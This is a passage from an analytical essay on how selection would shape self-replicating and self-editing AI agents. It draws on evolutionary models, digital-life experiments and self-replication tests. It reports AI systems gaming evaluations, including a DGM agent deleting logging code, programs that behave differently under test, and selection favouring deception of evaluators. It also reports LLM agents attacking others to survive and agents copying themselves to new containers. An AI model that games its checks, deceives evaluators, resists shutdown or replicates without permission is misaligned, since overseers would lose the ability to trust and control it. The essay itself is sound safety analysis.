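Frequent mutation can overturn Fisher's result, because a design that multiplies quickly may have children that mostly don't work. Biologists often picture this as a landscape in which each position is a possible design and its height is the fitness of that design. An organism on a tall, narrow peak has many offspring, but small changes send them over the edge. One on a low, broad hill has fewer offspring, and most of them remain on the hill. For a peak shaped like a bell curve and random mutations of a typical size, Harris gives the long-run growth factor of the population as

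λ = f_max × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

Here f_max is the height of the peak and d is the number of independent directions in which a design can vary. The ratio ν = σ²/s² is the spread of mutations, σ², divided by the squared width of the peak, s². When ν is zero, the fraction equals one and only the height matters.

In two dimensions, a narrow peak of height 2.0 with ν = 1 gives a growth factor of 2.0 × 0.38 = 0.76. A broad peak of height 1.5 with ν = 0.01 gives 1.5 × 0.90 = 1.36. Once both populations have settled into their long-run distributions, 1,000 individuals on the narrow peak would shrink to about 70 in ten generations, while 1,000 on the broad peak would grow to about 21,000. The narrow peak would have to be more than 3.5 high to match the broad peak's growth factor. With more dimensions, there are more ways for a change to do harm. In ten dimensions, the growth factors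 are 0.02 and 0.91, so even the population on the broad peak would shrink. *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different type of model, in which a population on a very high peak can die out if the peak is steep enough and mutations are large enough.

This effect, known as "survival of the flattest", has some experimental support. Claus Wilke and colleagues tested it with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and compete for processor time. Each contest was between two programs with a common ancestor, one adapted to a low mutation rate and the other to a high one. The first copied itself faster, but the second won once mutations became frequent enough. Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the contests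 and confirmed the effect. However, when they also randomised the starting conditions, the average mutation rate at which the winner changed rose from about 1.4 to 2.0 mutations per genome.

Experiments on living systems provide similar evidence. *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* describes an experiment with two viroids, tiny infectious RNA molecules that live in plants. The fast-growing but fragile viroid outcompeted the slower, robust one under normal conditions, but lost to it when ultraviolet light raised the mutation rate. Harris cites *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán and colleagues, 2007) as further experimental confirmation.

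Population size may also matter. Comas and colleagues found no consistent effect of it, but their smallest populations had 250 members. In *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size*, Aston, Channon and colleagues (2013) simulated smaller populations on a landscape with a narrow peak of height 15 and a broad peak of height 10. Populations of 100 or fewer lost the narrow peak at much lower mutation rates than large ones did. A rogue lineage would presumably start small, so it might be especially vulnerable to its own faulty edits.

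Self-editing agents can break their offspring often enough to affect how large their lineages grow. At the DGM's success rate on SWE-bench, an agent would have to make nearly two edited copies per generation (1 / 0.513 ≈ 1.95) to keep the number of working agents constant. A less capable agent whose edits worked nine times out of ten would need only 1.1, so it could leave a larger lineage despite a lower benchmark score.

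However, the rate of breakage is not fixed. *Gödel Agent* (2024) reports 100 runs in which an agent repeatedly rewrote itself to get better at a mathematics benchmark. Performance dropped temporarily in 92 of them, but only 14 finished with a worse agent than they started with, and four ended unexpectedly. An error-handling mechanism and the ability to go back to an earlier version helped the agent recover. Safeguards like these broaden the peak, since a bad edit does less harm. Editing less has the same benefit, so over many generations we might expect cautious editors to replace ambitious ones, unless ambitious edits bring large enough gains.

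The numbers from Harris's formula don't apply directly to AI agents, because the formula assumes that mutations are random and have no preferred direction, whereas a language model writes edits that are meant to help. Harris considers this assumption unsuitable for self-designing AI and uses a different model for it. But broken offspring can still harm a lineage even when edits aren't random.

### Evolution on a tree of programs

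In Harris's own model, each program designs its successors. The possible programs form a tree, with branches leading from each program to the ones it might design. The model assumes that evolution never returns to an earlier program, which is a reasonable simplification because the number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits.

Each program m has a fitness f_m, which is the amount of computing power that people allot to its descendants. Q_nm is the probability that, when m designs a successor, the successor is n. If y_n(t) is the amount of program n in generation t, then

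y_n(t + 1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

In each generation, people's decisions determine how much each program reproduces (f), and the programs determine what their offspring are like. Harris emphasises that people control only f. They can decline to run a design, but they can't choose which designs an AI will propose.

To compare lineages over the long run, Harris defines the lineage exponent. If Z_n(s) is the total size of program n's lineage after s generations, its exponent is

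g_n = lim Z_n(s)^(1/s), as s goes to infinity

Geometric mean fitness is a lineage's growth factor per generation, averaged by multiplying instead of adding. If a lineage of 100 agents grows by a factor of 1.4 for nine generations and then loses 95% of its members in the tenth, it ends with 103 agents. A slower lineage that also starts with 100, grows by a factor of 1.2 and loses only half of its members in the tenth generation ends with 258. The faster lineage has the higher ordinary average growth factor (1.27 compared with 1.13), but it ends up smaller because the loss in the tenth generation applies to everything it gained in the first nine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also judges agents by their descendants, but it uses the descendants' test results over a limited run.

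An agent's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the agent's. In one of Harris's examples, a program with a fitness of 1 designs two successors, with fitnesses of 1.5 and 0.5, and each later step up or down is half the size of the last. The weaker successor's descendants can approach a fitness of 1 but never exceed it, while the stronger one's can approach 2. The weaker branch may persist for a while, but its share of the population falls towards zero, as does the weaker branch's share at every later fork.

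Fitness need not rise in this model. If each program designs only one successor, slightly worse than itself, selection never has any variation to act on, and fitness can decline to zero. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance is zero in every generation, and the transmission term accounts for the entire decline. An agent that keeps rewriting its only copy risks the same decline.

#### Locked copies

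Harris considers two conditions that prevent such a decline. Under the weaker one, every program has at least a fixed probability η of producing a successor as fit as itself. Long-run growth is then at least η times the highest fitness any program can reach. This lower bound may be weak. For example, if η is 0.1 and the highest fitness is 2.0, the guaranteed growth factor is only 0.2.

The stronger condition is that every program has a probability of at least η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only makes copies like itself. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest reachable value. This happens because every good design leaves a line of exact copies that grows at the design's own rate, whatever its other descendants do. The fastest-growing of these lines eventually outnumber everything slower.

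Locked programs, which no longer redesign themselves, also eventually take over almost the whole population, and this is how evolution reaches the maximum in this model. A small and shrinking share of agents may go on exploring.

The upper limit on fitness is essential because, without it, a new design can be so successful that it swamps all the earlier locked copies, even if most of its own children are useless. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives a reason to expect a limit on benchmark performance. An agent that rewrites only its scaffold eventually reaches a ceiling set by its frozen base model, and must change the model to improve further. It is less clear that this ceiling limits how many copies an agent can make, since a mediocre agent with access to many servers could make a lot of them.

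#### Selection for deception

Harris then supposes that an AI's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and the other from deceiving its evaluators. Both parts have an upper limit, and a program inherits them independently, so a deceptive AI is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. If the locked-copy condition also holds, average fitness converges to the highest possible sum. This requires both parts to reach their maximum, so the population becomes as capable and as deceptive as it can be.

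This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions that deception always adds to fitness, takes nothing away from capability and is never punished. If people deleted every agent they caught deceiving them, some kinds of deception would lower fitness, and selection would favour only the kinds that people usually missed. Still, the result makes a common worry about human evaluation precise. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), which treats benchmark performance as a selection pressure on families of models, describes a related extreme called "alignment mimicry", in which models optimise only for passing the test and their values do not improve.

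Harris suggests basing reproduction on automated tests instead of human judgement, because this would remove the advantage of deceiving people. He accepts that agents could still exploit the tests. The DGM agent that got a perfect score by removing the logging code did this with no person judging it.

### If the environment allots the computing power

Harris models a setting in which a breeder allots the computing power, and he doesn't analyse what would happen if the environment allotted it. The conclusions in this table are inferences from his proofs, not results of his own.

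| Result in Harris's model | If each program's survival fitness is fixed | If conditions or rivals change it |
|---|---|---|
| Lineages with higher long-run growth take over | Holds for large populations | Holds for growth under the conditions that actually occur |
| Fitness need not rise | Holds | Holds |
| Locked copies bring fitness to its maximum | Holds | Can fail, because locked copies can't adapt |
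| Deceiving evaluators spreads | Only if deceiving someone brings in resources | The same, and people may learn to resist it |

Most of the results still hold in the middle column because the proofs assume that each program has a fixed fitness, but not that people chose that fitness. The population then approaches a maximum of survival fitness, and a program that scores well on benchmarks may be far from that maximum.

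But fixed fitness is a strong assumption for agents on the internet. Prices change, providers close accounts, and security teams learn to recognise software that has caused trouble. A locked copy that rents servers from one provider will keep trying to rent them after the provider blocks it. Locking protects good designs in Harris's theorem, but here it would prevent them from adjusting. A lineage might do best with a mixture of faithful and experimental copies, but the theorem does not give the right proportions.

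Whether a harness allocates the computing power also affects how much a lineage's absolute growth matters. A harness allocates its budget to the best agents available, however bad they are. Harris's model tracks shares of the population, so doubling or halving every program's fitness does not change the shares it predicts. Without a harness, a lineage whose agents leave an average of 0.9 successors each will eventually disappear, even if all its rivals average only 0.8.

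Chance can end a growing lineage too. The model treats population size as a continuous quantity, but a new lineage might consist of a single agent. Suppose each agent has a 60% chance of leaving two successors and a 40% chance of leaving none. Each agent leaves 1.2 successors on average, so the lineage should grow by a fifth each generation. If q is the probability that a lineage starting from one agent eventually dies out, then q = 0.4 + 0.6q², because either the agent leaves no successors or both of its successors' lineages die out. The extinction probability is the smaller solution, q = 2/3. Starting with ten such agents reduces the risk to under 2% if their failures are independent. The risk would stay much higher if they all relied on the same provider.

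Agents would no longer have an evaluator to deceive, but people would still control much of what they need, including servers, accounts and payments. If deceiving those people brought in resources without other disadvantages, Harris's argument would apply to survival fitness as well. His remedy of replacing human judgement with an automated test would not be available, because nobody would be in a position to make that change.

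### Rivals and people who respond

Harris acknowledges that the model's AIs don't communicate or form coalitions, and that they design their successors the same way regardless of what their rivals or people do. Harris also acknowledges that the model's tree structure rules out merging two programs or reusing part of an earlier one. These assumptions make the proofs possible, but some already fail in laboratory systems. For example, agents in the Mendel Gödel Machine learn from how agents in other lineages handled a task.

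When agents communicate, a trait can spread even if the lineage in which it arose dies out. For example, if one agent finds an efficient way to store backups and others adopt it, the practice can outlast the inventor's descendants. In Harris's equations, a trait can enter a lineage only when a program without the trait designs a successor that has it. Exchange between unrelated agents would therefore make any forecast from lineage exponents less reliable. It could also help a struggling population, since useful changes would no longer have to arise separately in each lineage.

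Competition makes an agent's fitness depend on how many others are doing the same thing. A method of earning money might support ten agents but not a thousand. As a successful design spreads, its growth factor falls, and a rarer design may overtake it. Locked copies then have no single "highest reachable fitness" to preserve. If security teams concentrated on the most common variants, that would also make being common a disadvantage.

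Two recent models include people's behaviour directly, and both concern AI systems that still depend on people. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), alignment means providing a service to humans that somewhat reduces an AI's own replication. The population occasionally suffers a shock, after which people may restore the aligned AIs first. Because selection depends on long-run growth, this protection can outweigh the reduced replication in normal times. But if self-directed AIs get the same help and rewards, alignment only reduces replication, and selection removes it.

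In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), the copies of an agent choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The behaviour that grows fastest depends on which choice human users reward, and how often. Applied to a rogue lineage, both models suggest that cooperative behaviour would last only where someone could identify cooperative agents and give them resources. Customers might do this to some extent by paying only for honest work. But nobody would restore the lineage after a shock, so it would have to rely on its own backups.

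### Replicators that choose how to replicate

*The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025) focuses on replicators that decide how many copies of themselves to run, a decision that programs in Harris's model don't make. A "strategic replicator" is a lasting lineage that has goals and a way of making decisions, controls a budget, and can start and stop copies of itself. Vallier treats the lineage as the player and its copies as temporary workers. An outside process also shifts resources towards lineages that perform better, usually measured by return on computing power.

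Suppose running an agent costs $10 a day and the available work brings in $100 a day, however many agents share it. A lineage that copies itself whenever it can will pass ten agents and start losing money. A strategic lineage would stop at ten or earlier, and shut some copies down if work declined. It could survive a bad month that bankrupted the first lineage, even if both lineages' agents were equally good at the work.

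Vallier's counterpart to Fisher's result allows for the effects that lineages have on each other:

df̄/dt = Var(f) + E

The extra term E covers changes in fitness from these effects, such as when one lineage's growth raises the price of servers for the rest. Average fitness still rises as long as the harm from E is always smaller than a fixed fraction γ of the variance, with γ below one. With a variance of 0.10, average fitness rises at a rate of 0.06 if the harm is 0.04, but falls if the harm is 0.12, even though selection is working normally. At γ = 1, the theory predicts that a stable balance can give way to endless cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the type that beats the most common one spreads until it is beaten in turn.

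Vallier also has an "alignment impossibility" theorem, under which systems with unrestricted power to change their goals, the rules of selection and their means of replication can escape from any stable arrangement. Vallier concludes that lasting alignment requires limits on what such systems may modify. DGM agents have such limits because they can't change how the harness picks parents. Agents in a rogue lineage might be able to change their goals and how they copy themselves. They might also influence the prices and security measures that determine which of them last, but they couldn't simply rewrite them.

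Vallier reports that a proof-checking program has fully verified two of the theory's seven laws, and that the others rest on some standard mathematical results. This supports the proofs, but it can't show that AI agents satisfy the axioms. One axiom requires innovation to be rare, so that selection has time to sort existing types before new ones appear. Agents that rewrite themselves in every generation would violate it. Harris's model allows constant redesign but leaves out the strategic choice about copying that Vallier's includes. Neither theory would therefore cover a rogue lineage that could both rewrite itself and manage its own numbers.

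## Digital evolution with no evaluator

The models in the previous section are based on assumed growth rates for each program. In artificial life, researchers can instead let programs compete for memory and processor time and see which ones multiply. These programs are tiny compared with an AI agent, but many copy themselves, and in some experiments no score affects which ones last.

### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray describes the best-known world of this kind, Tierra, in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Tierra is a virtual computer, simulated by software on an ordinary one. Its memory, called the "soup", holds 60,000 instructions. Ray began each run with a single handwritten program of 80 instructions. This ancestor finds its own beginning and end, works out its length, requests a free block of memory that long and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy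 then gets its own virtual processor, and both programs continue to copy themselves.

Programs in Tierra compete for processor time. Each program gets a short turn in a repeating cycle, so a program that can copy itself in fewer steps leaves more copies. The ancestor needs 839 steps for its first copy and 813 for each later one. After about 400,000 steps, roughly 375 of its descendants fill most of the soup. Once the soup is 80% full, a "reaper" starts removing programs from the front of a queue. New programs join at the back, so the oldest usually go first, but a program moves forward when it makes an error and can move back when it carries out certain difficult instructions correctly.

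Tierra also introduces the mutations. It flips about one bit in the soup for every 10,000 steps, and another for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. At this copying rate, roughly 3% to 8% of the ancestor's offspring would contain a copying error. Tierra occasionally executes an instruction slightly incorrectly, for example by adding two instead of one.

#### Parasites and their hosts

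In Tierra, a single flipped bit can turn the ancestor's offspring into parasites. Programs mark places in their own code with short patterns. When the flip occurs in instruction 42, the pattern at the start of the copying routine becomes identical to the one that marks the end of the program. The mutant therefore measures itself as 45 instructions long, and its offspring lack the copying routine. They can still reproduce by running the copying routine of a nearby host, because Tierra stops programs from overwriting each other's memory but lets them run the code in it.

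Parasites typically appeared within the first few million steps, which is only a few thousand births. They compete with their hosts for space but don't damage them directly. If parasites become too common, many have no host within reach. Their failed attempts to copy themselves count as errors, so the reaper removes these parasites and the hosts recover. The two populations rise and fall in cycles, like predators and prey.

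| Program | Length in instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copies itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a host's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself, and the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Can live off the resistant host |
| Hyperparasite | 80 | Copies itself and takes over the processors of parasites |
| Social program | 61 | Needs a similar program next to it |
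| Cheater | 27 | Sits between social programs and takes control as it passes between them |

Ray tested some of these relationships by putting two types in a soup together. The 45-instruction parasite coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor but soon disappeared when placed with resistant hosts. In freely evolving soups, resistant hosts dominated for long periods while new parasites kept appearing and failing to spread, although a 51-instruction parasite occasionally did spread.

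The hyperparasite differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions. When a parasite runs the hyperparasite's copying routine, the hyperparasite keeps control and replaces the parasite's stored location and size with its own, so the parasite's processor then makes copies of the hyperparasite. Hyperparasites drove parasites to extinction and left populations of close relatives, in which the smaller social programs could evolve.

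An exact copy of Tierra's ancestor had no fixed growth rate, unlike a locked copy in Harris's model. Ray concludes that much of the evolution in Tierra consisted of programs finding ways to exploit each other. Parasites could also preserve variety. Ray ran a community of 20 host types with evolution switched off, and only eight were left after 30 million steps. When he added one type of parasite to the same community, 16 types, including the parasite, remained after 35 million steps.

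#### What Ray supplied

Ray wrote the first program that could copy itself, set the mutation rates, built the reaper, and gave every program processor time just for existing. He notes that almost any random change to the machine code of real computers is fatal, so he designed a language in which mutated programs would often still work. He also used a virtual computer for safety, because programs evolving on real machines might become viruses that were hard to eradicate.

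The reaper evaluates programs to a small extent, because those that make many errors die sooner. But Ray's rule for allocating processor time had a larger effect. If every turn is equally long, short programs have an advantage. The smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reports that programs became up to 5.75 times as efficient within a few hours.

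When turns were proportional to a program's length, programs of around 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps. Programs of about 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within one or two million steps. In one run that favoured large programs, some grew to over 23,000 instructions. Evolution without an evaluator therefore tends to economise on whatever the environment makes scarce, which is not always program length.

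Two populations died out shortly after their dominant programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. The mutation rate per instruction had stayed the same, so a copy of a 1,400-instruction program would contain an average of 0.6 to 1.4 errors. Near the end of one run, the few programs that could still reproduce had only sterile offspring. This resembles the collapse that mathematical models predict for designs that small changes easily break, but these programs had been evolving successfully for a long time.

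### Tasks that earn processor time

Avida, a later system, combines survival with tasks that people choose. Its programs copy themselves and compete for processor time and space, as *Monomer abundance distribution patterns as a universal biosignature* (2011) describes. In the experiments in *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014), the system also rewards programs for performing nine logic operations, such as AND and OR. A program's growth rate then depends on how efficiently it copies itself and how well it exploits these rewards.

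Avida gives programs extra processor time for completing logic tasks, which lets them copy themselves faster. A program that can't do logic but copies itself efficiently may still leave more descendants than one that solves every task but copies itself badly. The score therefore affects reproduction less directly than in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, includes a case in which Avida programs evolved to behave differently when tested. To prevent increases in copying speed, Charles Ofria, who helped develop Avida, had his system test each mutant in a separate environment and delete it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds in the main population rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received inputs that occurred only in the test. Ofria then made the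 test inputs look like the real ones. Programs evolved that randomly performed or skipped the tasks that increased their copying speed, so some of them passed the test and copied faster afterwards.

These programs were not aware of being tested. The test removed fast copiers that also copied quickly during the test, and left those that happened not to. Any test that determines which agents survive could have the same effect if the agents differ in how they respond to the test conditions and their copies inherit those differences.

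### From random bytes to copying and arithmetic

Tierra and Avida start with programs that can already copy themselves. *Computational Life* (2024) started with random programs that couldn't copy themselves and used no explicit fitness function. Self-copying programs tended to arise from random interactions and self-modification, sometimes without background mutation. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that people still supplied the fixed interpreter that ran the programs.

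In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added a test to a soup of this kind. They filled it with 524,288 random programs, each 32 bytes long, in the machine code of a simple processor called the Z80. The programs were divided among 32 separate grids, or niches, each with a different polynomial for its programs to calculate, such as n² + n. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so programs need loops for the harder polynomials.

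In each round, every program has a 1 in 64 chance of a random change to one byte. The system then pairs programs up and tests the first of each pair on three numbers. If its answers are all correct, the pair interacts with a probability of 1.0, minus a penalty for long calculations. Otherwise, the probability is 0.3. In an interaction, the system joins the two programs, runs the combined 64 bytes and splits the result back into two programs. A program reproduces only if its own code overwrites its partner.

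Passing the test is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for leaving descendants. If we ignore the penalty, a program that fails the test but always copies itself correctly averages 0.3 copies per pairing in which it goes first. A program that passes must copy itself correctly more than 30% of the time to do better.

#### What evolved

Cicala and colleagues found that over a million rounds, copying and problem-solving consistently evolved together from random bytes, often in the same program. But as the earliest successful copiers spread, the number of solved tasks fell, because each copier was a long chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes and left no room for anything else.

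The tasks then affected how programs copied themselves. A more compact type of copier used a single instruction to copy a whole block of memory, and could work with as few as four bytes. It would have taken over even without the tasks, because it tolerated mutations better, but the tasks made this happen much faster. When Cicala and colleagues disabled that instruction and its close relatives, a type of copier that used a loop evolved instead. It consistently replaced the long chains when there were tasks, but without them the replacement was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

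The penalty on long calculations led programs to stop as soon as they had the answer. A minority stopped only during the test. The system stores the test number in a part of the processor that always holds zero during interactions, and these programs used the difference to detect the test. Some skipped their copying routine during the test, when copying had no lasting effect, which saved 32 to 46 steps. As in Ofria's experiment, programs behaved differently when tested, although here nobody was trying to stop them from reproducing.

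When the entire population worked on one polynomial at a time, it solved at most 15 of the 32, all of them simple. Giving programs partial credit for nearly correct answers didn't help. Harder polynomials became solvable with 32 niches and 5% of partners drawn from the whole population, because solutions to easy polynomials spread to other niches and became starting points for harder ones. With no exchange between niches, programs evolved to solve only the linear polynomials, and too much exchange also reduced success on the harder polynomials.

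In a more conventional version, the system made exact copies of the programs, which could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic. Comparing the two versions shows how much doing their own copying hindered the programs. The figures show how often programs solved each kind of polynomial in 2,000 runs.

| Polynomials | Programs copy themselves | System copies programs |
|---|---|---|
| 18 linear | Most runs | Most runs |
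| 10 quadratic | About 50–60% | Over 96% on average |
| 4 cubic | 3.8–7.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

In this rare direct comparison, programs whose reproduction was supplied did better at the tasks than programs that had to reproduce themselves. Even the smallest copier took up an eighth of a program's memory. An AI agent has far more room, so it would not face the same trade-off in storage. But it would face a similar one in money and processor time if every copy and backup used resources it could have spent on its work.

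### Surviving without winning

Ray quotes Cariani's remark that systems with their own evaluation criteria "would not be useful for accomplishing our purposes". In *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidgall and Hays (2021) evolved small neural networks on Atari games and robot simulations, and gave them no points for playing well. A network had some chance of being copied at every moment it was alive, so those that lived longer left more copies. The system did the copying, so these experiments tested selection by survival, not the networks' ability to reproduce.

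In *Pong*, a network died if it let the ball past its paddle. Some networks evolved to put the paddle in a place where the opponent returned the ball to the same spot forever, so nobody won or lost. In *Space Invaders*, the game ends when the player destroys the last alien, so the surviving networks destroyed all but one and kept dodging its shots. Both strategies are clever ways to stay alive, but they do poorly at what the games' designers had in mind.

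Schmidgall and Hays evolved a simulated robot arm that had to touch targets to gain energy. The arm evolved to spin rapidly, sweeping everywhere a target could be. When they made movement use energy, slow and precise reaching evolved instead. As in Tierra, which behaviour survived depended on what was scarce.

Richer worlds don't necessarily produce more advanced problem-solving. Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built *JaxLife*, a simulated world in which neural-network agents eat, reproduce with random mutations and can program robots. They prove that the robots could in principle carry out any computation, given a large enough world, but the agents evolved only rudimentary farming, tool use and communication. In one run, agents and robots created a strip of productive land, which later collapsed. If every agent dies, the system restarts with random networks, which would not happen outside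 a laboratory.

### Language models in Core War

All the programs and networks so far changed through random mutation. Language models can write deliberate changes, and *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used them to evolve programs that compete to survive. These programs, called warriors, play Core War, a game in which they share the memory of a virtual computer and compete to crash one another. Code and data occupy the same memory, so warriors can overwrite their rivals and themselves. The experiment evolved each new warrior against all the earlier ones. The warriors became more robust in general, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour.

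This partly answers an objection Ray raised in 1991. He thought Core War programs were unlikely ever to evolve, and pointed out that one version of their language has about 10¹¹ possible instructions, compared with Tierra's 32. With so many possibilities, a random change will rarely be useful. A language model can avoid most useless changes, so a language that suits human programmers may be good enough for evolution.

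However, *Digital Red Queen* has an evaluator. A warrior scores well by outlasting its rivals, and the researchers' program runs the contests and determines what happens next. The experiment therefore supports the idea that language models can improve programs' ability to survive attacks, but it doesn't show that such programs could reproduce and improve without someone organising the contests.

### Survival behaviour that did not evolve

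Language-model agents may also try to survive without any evolution. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami put agents into a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic model in which simple agents gather resources on a grid. Their grid has 30 by 30 squares. An agent uses two units of energy to move, one to stay put, and 150 to reproduce. It gains 50 units by stepping onto an energy source, and dies when its own energy runs out. Agents can also send messages, share energy, or kill another agent and take its energy.

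The prompt describes how agents can die but includes no instruction to survive. When energy was plentiful, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. To test behaviour under scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. They then repeated the test with one sentence added to the prompt, which told the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

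In another test, agents were instructed to fetch treasure from the north. Either the path was safe, or the prompt warned that they would have to cross poison that would soon kill them. The table shows how often agents attacked in the first test and followed the instruction in the second.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Went for the treasure (safe) | Went for the treasure (poison) |
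|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83.3% |

These results don't fit a single instinct very well, though Masumori and Ikegami call them evidence of "genuine survival instincts". Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials, yet always went into the poison when told to fetch the treasure. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison, but it never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3% of the scarcity trials. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six trials per condition. GPT-4o's fall from 83.3% to 16.7% would then be a drop from five attacks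 to one. An agent might also avoid the poison because it can't collect treasure once it is dead.

Selection over generations can't explain these results. The two agents in the scarcity test had no ancestors in the simulation, and 20 units of energy were far too few to reproduce. Agents reproduced in the larger simulations, but every agent in a population started with the same model and basic instructions, so the design gave no family a heritable tendency to attack or share that others lacked. The agents' choices varied, partly because the models' outputs are somewhat random. Like the forgotten subscription, this variation can affect which agents survive without changing the next generation.

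Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to the training data. People write a lot about danger, scarcity and conflict, and a model that learns to predict this text also learns how people tend to respond. The prompt then describes a situation where those responses are relevant, using words such as "die" and "kill". They found similar behaviour when they reworded the attack option, but the effect of the sentence about a game shows that the description of the situation can matter a lot, at least for GPT-4o.

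A rogue lineage could therefore show some survival behaviour before selection had time to act, though it might not be the behaviour that works best. An agent that has learned from human stories to fight over scarce energy may do worse than one that quietly moves to a cheaper server. If agents inherited such differences, selection could then favour moving, even if the training data had made fighting more likely at first.

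### From tiny programs to AI agents

The tendency to economise seems the most likely of these results to carry over to AI agents, because it requires few conditions. It occurred in Tierra, the Z80 soup and the simulated robot arm, which used quite different kinds of program. For agents that had to pay their own running costs, the scarce resource might be calls to a language model, which would disadvantage scaffolds that make many attempts at every problem.

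Parasitism depends more on the design of the world. Tierra allowed any program to run its neighbours' code, and parasites would not have evolved in the same way without this rule. Agents on separate, well-protected servers would have fewer chances to exploit each other. But copies of the same agent might share accounts, tools or backups. If one copy stopped making backups and relied on its siblings' instead, it would save money and could multiply faster, until too few siblings were making them. This sort of dependence could lead to arms races, as it did in Tierra, even if no agent had conflict as a goal.

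There is much less evidence that survival alone produces general problem-solving. Avida and the Z80 soup produced programs that could do logic or arithmetic, but the experimenters had rewarded those skills. Even with rewards, cubic polynomials were difficult for the Z80 programs, partly because 32 bytes leave little room for a complicated solution. Larger programs in larger worlds might do better. JaxLife's results are a reason not to assume they would, although its runs were short compared with biological evolution.

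Time is another difference. Ray's longest run lasted 2.86 billion steps, or roughly 9,000 generations if the soup were full of programs like the ancestor. A lineage of agents producing one generation a day would need about 25 years to match this. Agents that design their own changes might need far fewer generations, but we can't estimate how many from random mutation in a tiny program.

AI agents also wouldn't have to evolve problem-solving from nothing, because their base model already provides it. The more important question is whether selection for survival would preserve the use of that ability. In one of Schmidgall and Hays's experiments, networks played a boxing game and died if they fell behind on points. The match ended early if either boxer reached 100 points. The first successful networks beat their opponent quickly. Their descendants lived longer by dodging punches, scoring only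 when they had to, and waiting for the clock to run out.

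## Tests of whether AI agents can copy themselves

The ancestor in Tierra reproduced by copying its 80 instructions into free memory. An AI agent has to copy much more, including a base model that can take up over 100 gigabytes. The copy also needs the scaffold, software to run the model, and a powerful enough machine. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the harness sets up each new agent. Several groups have tested whether agents can set up copies of themselves.

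An agent can copy its base model only if it can access the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Many companies keep the weights of their best models private and let agents use the models over the internet. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, point out that such an agent and its copy would both stop if the company switched off its server. They therefore mainly tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

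### From separate skills to a complete copy

Early tests by AI developers split replication into smaller tasks. According to Pan and colleagues, OpenAI's tasks included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked agents to install Mistral-7B, a small model. Both companies reported that their systems could complete only a few of the key tasks. An agent that installs Mistral-7B has some of the skills it would need to replicate, but it has not copied itself.

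For *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process of self-replication by telling two agents to copy themselves. The agent based on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in five of ten trials, and the one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten.

Pan and colleagues then put 32 models into the same scaffold and gave each ten trials. They told the agent to create a running copy of itself in a second container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer. They gave it login details for obtaining the container but no procedure. The agent had to find its own files, transfer them, and start both the model and the scaffold. The researchers had deliberately left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so the agent also had to notice that it was missing.

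Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once. The two best models the paper names, Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each succeeded in seven of ten trials. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which can run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three. Models with higher scores on LiveBench, a general benchmark, tended to do better (a correlation of 0.69), and none with an average score below 39 succeeded. The individual rates are rough because each model had only ten trials. Seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate between about 40% and 90%.

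A trial counted as a success if the copy was running and responded to a greeting. The researchers then deleted both containers, so the copies had no chance to copy themselves.

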